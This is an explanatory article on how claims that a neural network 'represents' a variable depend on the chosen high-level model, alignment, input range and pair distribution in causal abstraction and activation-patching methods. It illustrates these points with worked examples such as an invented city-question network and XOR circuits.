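# How claims about what a neural network knows depend on the chosen variables and inputs

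## How swapping activations supports a claim about what a network knows

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, each of which produces a number called its activation. A large language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, produces millions of activations for a single sentence. Anyone with access to the network can read every activation, but the numbers explain very little by themselves because none comes with a meaning attached. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for an algorithm that a person can follow and that matches what happens inside the network. Researchers often state their findings as claims about knowledge, such as that a network "represents" the country a city lies in or "encodes" the sum of two digits. Such a claim is a knowledge attribution, and it needs evidence from inside the network.

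One kind of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts the fact from them. If the probe predicts well, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe detects information that plays no part in producing the output.

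Swapping activations closes that gap by intervening in the computation. The experimenter runs the network on one input, overwrites part of its activity with the values that part had on another input, and checks whether the output changes as it should if that part carries the fact. The expected change is defined by a small causal model, which the experimenter writes beforehand. If the network and the small model respond to matching interventions in the same way, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

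### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the theory, defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that determines a variable's value from the values of the others. For example, a model can add three numbers x, y and z by first computing S = x + y and then outputting S + z. On the input 1, 3, 5, S is 4 and the output is 9.

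An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, S is 9 on the input 4, 5, 6. If we run the model on 1, 3, 5 but fix S at 9, the output is 14, which an ordinary run on 1, 3, 5 would not give. The intervention shows how S affects the output separately from z.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, their values are real numbers, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and simple functions that connect one layer to the next. The network is the low-level model of the task, and the small model with readable variables is the high-level model, which is a hypothesis about how the network does the task. A network that adds three numbers correctly might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, or all three in one step. Its answers to ordinary inputs would be the same in every case.

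### A network that answers questions about cities

In this invented example, a network N correctly answers two questions about each of six cities: Lyon, Nice, Madrid, Seville, Milan and Osaka. For Lyon, the questions are "What language is spoken where Lyon is?" and "What is the capital of the country where Lyon is?"

The high-level model H has four variables. City and Question are the inputs, Country depends only on City, and Answer depends on Country and Question. Answer is either the country's official language or its capital, depending on the question.

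The example also assumes that one site in N (the vector of activations at one layer and one word position) encodes the country, and that the later layers compute the answer from that site and the question. A real experimenter would have to test both assumptions.

A swap uses two inputs. The base input is the one N will process, here "What language is spoken where Lyon is?". The source input, the same question about Madrid, only supplies a value. We first run H to get the prediction. On the base input, Country is France and Answer is French. On the source input, Country is Spain. Running H on the base input with Country fixed to Spain gives the predicted answer, Spanish.

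We then run the network N on the source and record the vector at the site. Next, we run N on the base, replace the vector at the site with the recorded one, and let the later layers finish. N outputs "Spanish", as H predicted, even though the question still contains the word "Lyon". In the run on the capital question about Lyon, inserting the same recorded vector changes the output from "Paris" to "Madrid".

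The source and base can contain different questions. Suppose the vector comes from the capital question about Madrid and goes into the language question about Lyon. H still predicts Spanish, because the intervention takes Country from the source and keeps Question from the base. If N had output "Madrid", the vector would have carried information about the question as well as the country, and the hypothesis that the site corresponds to Country would have failed that test.

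This operation is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. A matching result on one pair of inputs proves little, and a tutorial from Stanford AI Lab describes it as "a piece of evidence". Only agreement on all inputs establishes that the site and the variable have the same causal role.

### Alignment and the commuting condition

The comparison assumed a match between Country and that site, which an alignment makes explicit. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a part of the network, with no overlap between parts, and a function τ that translates the state of that part into a value of the variable. In the city example, City and Question are matched with the words of the input, Answer with the output, and Country with the site. H does not describe the other activations in N, which stay unmatched. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three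 operations: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, but nobody knows in advance which vectors at the site mean France. The usual solution is to give each vector the value that Country takes in H on the input that produced it, so the vector from a question about Lyon is translated as France. If a question about Milan produced exactly the same vector, the abstraction would not hold, because no function could translate that vector into both France and Italy. Vectors that no input produces have no translation, so setting the site to one of them would not correspond to setting Country to any value. The experimenter therefore swaps in recorded activations instead of making up vectors.

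With an alignment in hand, the requirement fits on one line. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give it in this form, here with N for the network:

$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here x is an input and I ← i is the intervention that sets the activations I to the values i. On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome into the terms of H. On the right side, we translate the input and the intervention first and then run H. The two operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. For the swap above, we get Spanish on the left side by overwriting the site in N and reading the output word, and on the right side by setting Country to Spain in H and reading Answer.

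When the equation holds for every input and every intervention that τ can translate, H is a constructive abstraction of N under that alignment. Geiger and colleagues stress that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on the particular alignment. The condition also does not favor a simpler H. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks that any circuit, a working part of a network, counts as an interpretation of itself, which satisfies the mathematics but is not useful.

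### Interchange intervention accuracy

For a toy network, one can check every case. The theory paper of 2025 gives the example of a hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and tests whether both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The network's designers chose the weights so that the network would agree with the obvious algorithm (compare the first pair, compare the second pair, compare the results) in every case, and it does.

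A trained language model accepts far too many inputs for such a check, and it would rarely pass every test anyway. Researchers therefore report how often the swaps come out right. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested base-source pairs on which the network's output after the swap is what the high-level model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \sum_{b,\,s} P(b,s)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,\tau(N_{\mathrm{site} \leftarrow s}(b)) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(\tau(b))\,\big]$$

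The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree for base b and source s, and 0 if they differ. The subscripts mean that the site in N and the matching variable X in H are set to the values they have on s. The input range is the set of inputs from which b and s can be drawn, and the pair distribution, P(b, s), is how often each pair comes up. In the city example, six cities and two questions make 12 inputs and 144 ordered pairs. If every pair counts equally and the site carries the country as stipulated, IIA is 1. If the outputs had differed for 18 of the pairs, IIA would be 126/144, or 0.875.

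The experimenter chooses P in the formula. Geiger and colleagues weighted all combinations of inputs equally in 2023, while the definition in the 2025 theory allows any probability distribution over interventions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, IIA is the proportion of successful pairs in the experimenter's dataset. In the extreme case where base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

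IIA is also limited because it compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the measure does not account for the high-level model's other variables or how they connect. A swap that yields "Spanish" counts as a success regardless of what happened between the site and the output.

### Finding the variable: distributed alignment search

Most of this comes from one group, then largely at Stanford. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced the interchange intervention in 2020, in work on how networks handle negation. The group's 2021 paper set out three stages: write down a high-level model, search for an alignment, and test the alignment with swaps. In its case study, networks decided whether one sentence follows from another, on sentences full of nested words like "every" and "not". A network based on BERT, a widely used language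 model of the time, got 88% of the hardest test set right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. In the swaps, the BERT network partly followed the tree-shaped logic that had generated the right answers, and the LSTM did not. IIA followed in 2022.

The search was the weak point. Experimenters tried one group of neurons after another, which takes a great deal of computing and assumes that each variable has some neurons to itself. That assumption fails even in tiny networks. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network one can check on a pocket calculator. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

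$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The high-level model stores the first input in one variable, the second in another, and combines them. Match the first variable with h₁ and try a swap with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). The high-level model now has "true" in both variables and predicts "true". In the network, h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, and the output is "false". Working through all sixteen base-source pairs turns up no other failure, so IIA for this variable is 15/16, or about 0.94, but one failure is enough to rule out exact abstraction under this alignment.

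The problem is the choice of coordinates. The hidden units fully encode both inputs, but rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a bit of both. Rotating the vector (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives coordinates x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again changes the hidden units to 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the output is "true". When the swaps are made in the rotated coordinates, all sixteen pairs agree. A researcher who had looked only at single neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network did not implement the algorithm.

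In this example the angle is known. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the 2023 paper introduced, learns the rotation from data.

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activation vector at the chosen site in each run. Call them h_b and h_s.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which re-expresses them in new coordinates without losing anything.
3. Keep the base's coordinates, except for the first k, which come from the source.
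4. Multiply by the inverse of R to get back to the network's own coordinates, put the result in the site, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the two come closer. Repeat over many pairs.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = R^{-1}\big(\mathrm{rest}(R\,h_b) + \mathrm{first}_k(R\,h_s)\big)$$

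where first_k keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and "rest" does the opposite. Only R changes during training. The network's weights stay frozen, and so does the high-level model. The site and the number k remain choices for the experimenter, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS still requires a manual search over k. The function that the experimenter applies before the swap, here R, is the alignment map.

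A rotation is useful in the city network because a site can carry several things at once. If the vector held both the country and the type of question, swapping the whole vector would move both. A suitable R would put the country in the first k coordinates and leave the question type in the others.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the two-pairs task described above, with random vectors in place of shapes. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found an alignment in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00 for the model that computes both comparisons. A search through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, where guessing would score 0.50. DAS did not find a good alignment for every high-level model that gives correct answers on all inputs. One such model, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves the comparing to the end, never scored above 0.55. These figures come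 from the pairs on which DAS had trained the rotation, and from the best of three attempts, so they show how good a match exists more than how well it carries over to new pairs.

### The claim written out in full

DAS and IIA are now everyday tools, and the step from score to knowledge attribution is a short one. In the pronoun study, "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies DAS to test whether certain cues "are represented" in a language model's activations. As shorthand this is harmless, provided that everyone knows what it is short for. (Whether a high score is enough even then is in dispute. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, argue that it is necessary but not sufficient.)

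The full claim about the cities covers the two questions about these six cities, with all 144 base-source pairs drawn equally often. The claim is that replacing the first k coordinates of the site after rotation R with the source's coordinates makes N give the answer that H gives when its Country variable takes the source's value, in at least 95% of cases. In general, "network N represents X" is short for a relation with six terms: N, a high-level model that contains X, an alignment, an input range, a pair distribution and a required score.

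| Term of the relation | In the city example | What is left of it in "N represents the country" |
|---|---|---|
| Network | N | its name |
| High-level model | City, Question, Country, Answer and their mechanisms | the name of one variable |
| Alignment | Country matched to k coordinates of one site, after rotation R | nothing |
| Input range | two questions about six cities | nothing |
| Pair distribution | all 144 pairs equally often | nothing |
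| Required score | IIA of at least 0.95 | nothing |

The everyday sentence keeps only two of the six, and it reduces the high-level model to a word. Parts of the longer form already appear in the theory. Sutter and colleagues treat faithfulness as a joint property of the algorithm, the network and the alignment map. Geiger and colleagues' approximate version of causal abstraction includes a probability distribution over interventions and a cutoff that the score must exceed, and it lets the researcher choose both. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks researchers to state the distributions of inputs and interventions for every such score. In one of Asiaee's examples, each high-level coordinate is included in a swap with probability p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 turns a claim about mild disturbances into a claim about severe ones, though the network and the explanation stay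 the same.

The analyst chooses nearly everything in the table except the network. The framing of a knowledge attribution consists of the variables, how finely they divide the cases, the permitted alignment maps, the input range and the pair distribution. Suppose one group runs its swaps on the six cities and finds an IIA of 0.98, while another adds three hundred small towns and finds 0.70. If both required at least 0.95, the first would report that N represents the country and the second would report that it does not. Each could be right about the claim it tested.

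## Different sets of variables that fit the same network

Every other choice in the framing depends on the high-level model, because an experimenter has to name a variable before searching for it. Most tasks allow several high-level models. For example, a model that adds x, y and z could store x + y or y + z as its intermediate value. Both versions always give the same answers, so an experimenter cannot tell from the network's answers to ordinary sums which one describes it.

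Suppose an experimenter has found a site that seems to hold an intermediate sum in a network that adds x, y and z. Replacing the site's value on a base input with its value on a source input can show which sum it holds. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source is (4, 5, 7). If the site holds x + y, its new value is 9, z is still 3, and the output is 12. If the site holds y + z, its new value is 12, x is still 1, and the output is 13.

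The source determines which models a swap can tell apart. From the base (1, 2, 3) to the source (4, 5, 7), x rises by 3, y by 3 and z by 4, and each model predicts 6 plus the rises of the two numbers in its stored sum. The models that store x + z and y + z both predict 13, so an output of 13 rules out x + y but leaves two candidates. With the source (4, 6, 8), the rises are 3, 4 and 5, and the models that store x + y, x + z and y + z predict 13, 14 and 15. With the source (4, 5, 6), every number rises by 3 and all three models predict 12. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 and the pairs of base and source are random, x + y and y + z give the same prediction for 6.7% of pairs. A network that stored y + z perfectly at the site would therefore have an IIA of 0.067 for x + y. Even a network that passes every swap for x + y may not have added x and y yet, since a site that holds them separately (a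 finer variable than their sum) passes the same tests.

### Choosing interventions that separate the candidates

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of elimination into a procedure. Given a list of candidate models that all fit the observed data, the experimenter picks an intervention on which at least two candidates disagree, runs it on the real system, and removes every candidate that predicted the wrong result. Interventions are permitted only if they stay within a set limit on how far they depart from the observed case. The experimenter repeats these steps until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the results of all permitted interventions, including those that nobody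 ran.

Ordinary data cannot give that guarantee. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method that uses only such data has a worst-case error rate on interventions of at least half the largest disagreement between two candidates that fit the data. More data of the same kind does not lower this bound if it never includes the cases that would distinguish the candidates.

One experiment uses images of three handwritten digits in which the ink's hue tracks the digit's size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. When a single digit was edited, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, exactly the rate at which hue-based labels would have differed from them. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to.

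The method depends on the list of candidates including the true model. If no candidate survives, the experimenter learns that the true model was missing from the list. But in some of the tests, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and certificates covering interventions on that unit could then be wrong without any warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random revealed 69% of these wrong certificates. Interpretability researchers usually have an incomplete list, because nobody can write down every algorithm that a large network might be running.

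### Small networks with thousands of explanations

Researchers can test almost every possible explanation of a sufficiently small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways, one starting from parts of the network and the other from candidate algorithms.

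The researchers first enumerated the network's circuits, meaning subsets of its units and connections, and ran each one as a separate network. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR without error. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The researchers then took two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and searched the network for groups of units that matched those gates. They tested each match by replacing the units' activations with activations from another input and checking whether the network gave the output the algorithm predicted. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm.

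A unit in another XOR network can be read as either of two gates. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. To read the unit as a gate, the analyst picks a cutoff and counts any activation above it as 1. With a cutoff of −0.003, the unit is 1 unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. With a cutoff of 0.321, it is 1 only if both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. One circuit that contains this unit has 24 consistent readings, 12 with the unit as a NAND gate and 12 with it as a NOR gate.

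The 45,543 readings only had to match the activations on ordinary inputs, and no intervention tested them. The 159 alignments passed swap tests, but Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. That is reasonable if the question is where the network does something, but location matters less for a claim that the network computes "at least one input is 1" somewhere.

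Some of the surviving algorithms are also more similar than they look. In the network with the NAND-or-NOR unit, the search tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed the swap tests. One combines "at least one" with "not both". Another uses the same units but exchanges the values 0 and 1, so it combines "neither" with "both". The other two build XOR from the same parts, then add a step that makes no difference on ordinary inputs. In that network, at least, the four formulas are roughly one algorithm written in different notations and located in different places.

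The problem gets worse as networks get larger. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of alignments that passed the swaps rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These numbers fell as networks were trained on more gates at once, up to about four. A larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a count on a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but they want a reason why it would.

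They argue that whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, even if another would work as well, but understanding what the network is doing requires stricter criteria than the current ones. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for the activations it leaves out, and to test it against several criteria. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities and make the same predictions.

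A claim about what a network knows falls under the stricter purpose because it specifies one variable. If another variable passes the same tests, the tests give no reason to choose the first over the other.

### Four models of a price comparison

Two years earlier, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had compared rival high-level models of a much larger network in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. They gave Alpaca two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and a price, and told it to say yes only if the price fell between the amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote down four high-level models that each solve the task perfectly, and searched Alpaca for the models' variables with a version of DAS that learns the number of coordinates k along with the rotation.

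| High-level model | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | the same, plus whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two bounds together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

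The models can predict different answers after the same swap. Suppose the base has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and a price of 3.00, and the source has a range of 4.00 to 8.00 and a price of 5.00. The answer to both is yes. Both prices are above their lower bounds, so the left-boundary model predicts that swapping its variable changes nothing. The bracket model predicts no, because the swap gives the base the source's range, and 3.00 is below 4.00. The midpoint model also predicts no, because 3.00 is 3.00 away from the source's midpoint of 6.00, and the base's range extends only 2.00 on either side of its midpoint.

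The two boundary models scored clearly higher than the other two, which did little better than a random rotation. Many swaps succeed by chance because the output is only yes or no. The left-boundary alignment also worked on new amounts. A rotation learned on the range 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51.

The experiment gives weaker evidence for choosing between the two successful models, since the second contains the first's variable and adds another. The IIA was slightly lower with two variables, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a harder search. The evidence against the other models also covers only the places searched, which were seven layers and the word positions from the first digit of the price onward, plus one earlier position as a control. The midpoint and the bracket depend only on the bounds, which come earlier in the prompt. A language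 model can look back at earlier positions, so the search could have missed a variable stored there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search does not prove that a structure is missing, that they could test only the models they thought of, and that even an IIA of 1 would identify a correct structure that is "perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### Models that each fit some of the inputs

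An IIA of 0.86 means that the high-level model fails to predict the network's output for 14% of the swaps. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a different high-level model might predict those outputs correctly. Their main example is x + y + z, with numbers from 1 to 10. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it solved the task perfectly. At every layer, they used DAS to search for seven possible variables: each number alone, each sum of two, and the total.

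Through layer 4, the search found x, y and z as separate variables. At layer 11 it found only their total. In the layers between, the two best candidates were x + y and z alone, but neither fitted completely. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that x + y fitted better than the other two-number sums because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at y can use x but not z.

The total had an IIA of 1 at every layer, even the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. This is because the high-level model for the total only requires that something in the layer determines the output. Swapping enough of the layer replaces the whole problem with the source problem, so the network gives the source's answer. In the early layers, then, "the network represents x" and "the network represents x + y + z" both pass their tests, but the second claim is almost uninformative despite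 its perfect score.

To deal with the middle layers, Pîslar and colleagues combine models so that the variables depend on the input. A combined model might use x + y for some sums, y + z for others, and no intermediate variable for the rest. A model with no intermediate variables is always faithful but uninformative, so they judge combined models on both IIA and strength, the number of inputs for which the model uses an intermediate variable. On the addition task and a second task in Boolean logic, combined models covered more inputs than any single model at every level of IIA.

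The partial scores may mean that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs, but a rotation that captured x + y slightly inaccurately on all inputs would also produce partial scores. Combining models can also improve the score because the analyst assigns each input to whichever model works for it, so an improvement is stronger evidence if it holds on sums that weren't used to make the assignments. If the layer does represent different quantities for different inputs, we have to narrow the claim about what the network knows from "the network represents x + y" to "the network represents x + y on these sums".

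### One circuit with two sets of variables

In all these cases the experimenters disagreed, at most, about which variable a part of the network carries. The division into parts is itself open to choice. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show this with a circuit for the two-pairs task from the DAS experiment. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. Its basic operation is XNOR, which is 1 if two values are equal and 0 otherwise. The obvious description has one intermediate variable for each pair:

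$$B_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \qquad C = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

The other description uses different intermediate variables:

$$D_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \qquad D_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}\big(\mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2),\, \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)\big), \qquad C = D_2$$

In an ordinary run, D₁ always has the same value as B₁. D₂ is computed directly from all four inputs and is already the final answer, which the output copies, so nothing depends on D₁. Still, the values in each description can be calculated from those in the other. B₁ equals D₁, and D₂ equals XNOR(B₁, B₂). B₂ equals XNOR(D₁, D₂), because applying XNOR twice with the same value restores the original value.

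In the first description, setting B₁ to 0 is a simple intervention on one variable. B₂ still compares the second pair, and C becomes the opposite of B₂. Getting the same result in the second description requires setting D₁ to 0 and also giving D₂ a new mechanism, the opposite of XNOR(A₃, A₄), which no longer depends on the first pair. So fixing one value in the first description means changing part of the computation in the second. The values below are for the input (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match.

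| | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set D₁ to 0 and change nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the same thing in reverse. Setting D₁ alone to 0 does not change the output. In terms of B₁ and B₂, that intervention changes both variables, and the two changes cancel out.

Suppose an engineer has wired the circuit according to the second description. An experimenter swaps D₁ between inputs, finds that the output never changes, and reports that the circuit registers whether the first pair matches but does not use this information. A second experimenter translates D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂ before each swap and translates back afterward. Swapping B₁ then always has the effect that the first description predicts, so the second experimenter reports that the circuit uses the match.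 Neither made a mistake. Their reports differ because they allowed different alignment maps. A rotation would not have been enough for the second experimenter's translation, because XNOR is not a linear function.

Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. Sutter and colleagues showed that with no limit on that class, nearly any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Geiger and colleagues still accept that the circuit with D₁ and D₂ implements the pair-by-pair algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translated interventions give complete control over the output. They also grant that many people will feel this is not how the circuit works, and they attribute this feeling to ideas about what makes a good explanation.

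### Specifying the effect of a variable without the whole algorithm

If several high-level models predict the same results for swaps, an experimenter might not need most of the high-level model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* develops this idea, starting from the fact that IIA uses only the high-level model's output. The experimenter lists the answers that the variable can lead to and gives a rule for how a swap should change the answer. The method then learns a carrier, a small set of directions in the activations, such that swapping it changes the network's answer according to the rule.

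In a simple case with multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the correct option. The base question asks what color coconuts are and lists four colors, labeled X, C, P and A, with brown second. In the source question, the fourth option is correct. The answer list is the base's four labels in order, and the rule moves the answer to the source's position, so the base's answer should change from C to A. Researchers don't have to specify how a network might find the right option. They also don't have to supply correct answers, because the training target is the network's own probabilities for the source's four labels, matched by position to the base's labels.

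This method does about as well as DAS, which needs an executable algorithm and a prepared set of input pairs. For the position variable, the IIA averaged over layers was 76%, 80% and 75% on three small open models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), against published DAS results of 77%, 77% and 78%. With the same data and training budget, the two methods performed about equally well. The new method also works on tasks for which no full algorithm is available. No short program can answer school science questions correctly, but swapping the learned carrier made Gemma give the source's answer in 94.8% of pairs. In the pairs where Gemma had the source question wrong, the swap carried over its wrong answer 85.9% of the time. With a carrier trained on the correct answers, this fell to 72.1%, so that carrier had partly learned the task rather than the network.

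The rule still depends on the analyst's choice of variable, however. For x + y + z, the new answer would be the source's x + y plus the base's z under one rule, and the base's x plus the source's y + z under another. Writing either rule means deciding which sum to look for, so the method saves little work in this case. The paper acknowledges a similar limit for the carried digit in two-digit addition, where writing the list of answers requires solving the task. Because the method makes no claim about the rest of the computation, its result is weaker than a full causal abstraction but also harder to get wrong.

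Showing that a variable fits a network does not settle which part of the network, or carrier, holds it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* acknowledges that more than one carrier may support the same rule, and that a carrier may change the output by a route unrelated to the variable. In one of its tests, the result also depended on the type of label. A carrier trained on questions with letter labels moved the base question's answer to the source question's position in every pair where both questions had lowercase letters. It did so in fewer than half of the pairs where the base question had digits, although Gemma answers 95% of such questions correctly.

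## How coarse or fine the variables are

The experimenter also has to choose a variable's granularity, meaning how finely it divides the cases. In the city example, Language is coarser than Country because it merges countries that share an official language. The original six cities are in France, Spain, Italy and Japan, which each have a different language, so Country and Language group them identically. Swaps among these cities therefore cannot show which variable the site in N carries. The two variables group Vienna and Berlin differently, because Austria and Germany are different countries with the same language.

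### Merging and splitting values in the city network

Suppose N also answers both questions correctly about Vienna and Berlin, and the site still carries the country. Eight cities and two questions make 16 inputs and 256 base-source pairs. For language questions, Language can replace Country as the middle variable of the high-level model. A vector from either Vienna or Berlin makes N answer "German", and the model with Language predicts the same. It predicts N's answer correctly for all 128 pairs whose base asks for a language.

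The coarse model fails on some questions about capitals. When the base is a question about the capital of the country where Lyon is, a vector from Vienna makes N answer "Vienna" and a vector from Berlin makes it answer "Berlin". The coarse model sets Language to German in both cases, so it makes the same prediction both times, and at least one is wrong. If it predicts Berlin, it fails on the 16 pairs that combine a capital question with Vienna as the source, and IIA is 240/256, or about 0.94.

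We could keep Language but let the high-level model find capitals directly from City. Unlike the first model, this one answers all 16 ordinary questions correctly. But IIA falls to 152/256, or about 0.59, because the model predicts that swapping the site never affects a capital question, whereas N's answer changes whenever the source city is in another country.

Splitting values too finely is harder to detect. Suppose the high-level model's intermediate variable is the city, so that Lyon and Nice count as different values. Both cities lead to the same two answers, so every swap still produces the predicted output and IIA is 1. But if the site holds the same vector for Lyon and Nice, N doesn't represent the city there, and IIA doesn't reflect this because it is computed only from outputs. To catch the mistake, the experimenter has to compare the vectors or find a question that has different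 answers for Lyon and Nice.

### When a coarse variable has a definite effect

The problem with Vienna and Berlin illustrates why every low-level way of setting a coarse variable must have the same high-level effect. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of replacing three variables with their sum, which works only if any two settings with the same sum lead to the same outcome.

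Total cholesterol is the standard example of a variable that is too coarse. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) takes the example from Spirtes and Scheines, who used it to show what can go wrong when researchers choose causal variables. Experimenters put patients on diets that changed their total cholesterol, to see how it affected heart disease. Some found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and according to Rubenstein and colleagues, LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. Adding 20 units of either one raises the total by the same amount, but the effect on risk depends on which was added, so "raising total cholesterol by 20" has no single effect to measure.

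Total cholesterol could still be a good variable for other purposes. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post that explains the condition, notes that some other disease might depend only on the total. Similarly, Language is a good variable for only one of the two questions about cities.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) distinguishes two steps that coarsening can involve. The first groups several variables into one, and the second merges values of the group. In the paper's example, a food scientist groups the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish, then treats two dishes as equal if they have the same number of calories. At 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate and 9 per gram of fat, a dish of 90 grams of carbohydrate and a dish of 40 grams of fat both have 360 calories. Grouping alone loses no information, since the group's value can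 still list all three amounts. Merging the two dishes becomes a problem if they affect body weight differently, because calories then fail as a cause of body weight in the way that total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart disease.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the condition into a definition. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions and with random background factors, so an intervention leads to a probability distribution over outcomes. As in an alignment, τ translates low-level states into high-level ones, and a second function, ω, does the same for interventions. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

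$$\tau\big(P_{\mathrm{low}}^{\,\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_{\mathrm{high}}^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

This is the commuting condition for probability distributions, where do(i) means that we carry out intervention i. The equation has no solution for total cholesterol, because the two diets would have to correspond to the same high-level intervention, which can produce only one distribution of heart disease.

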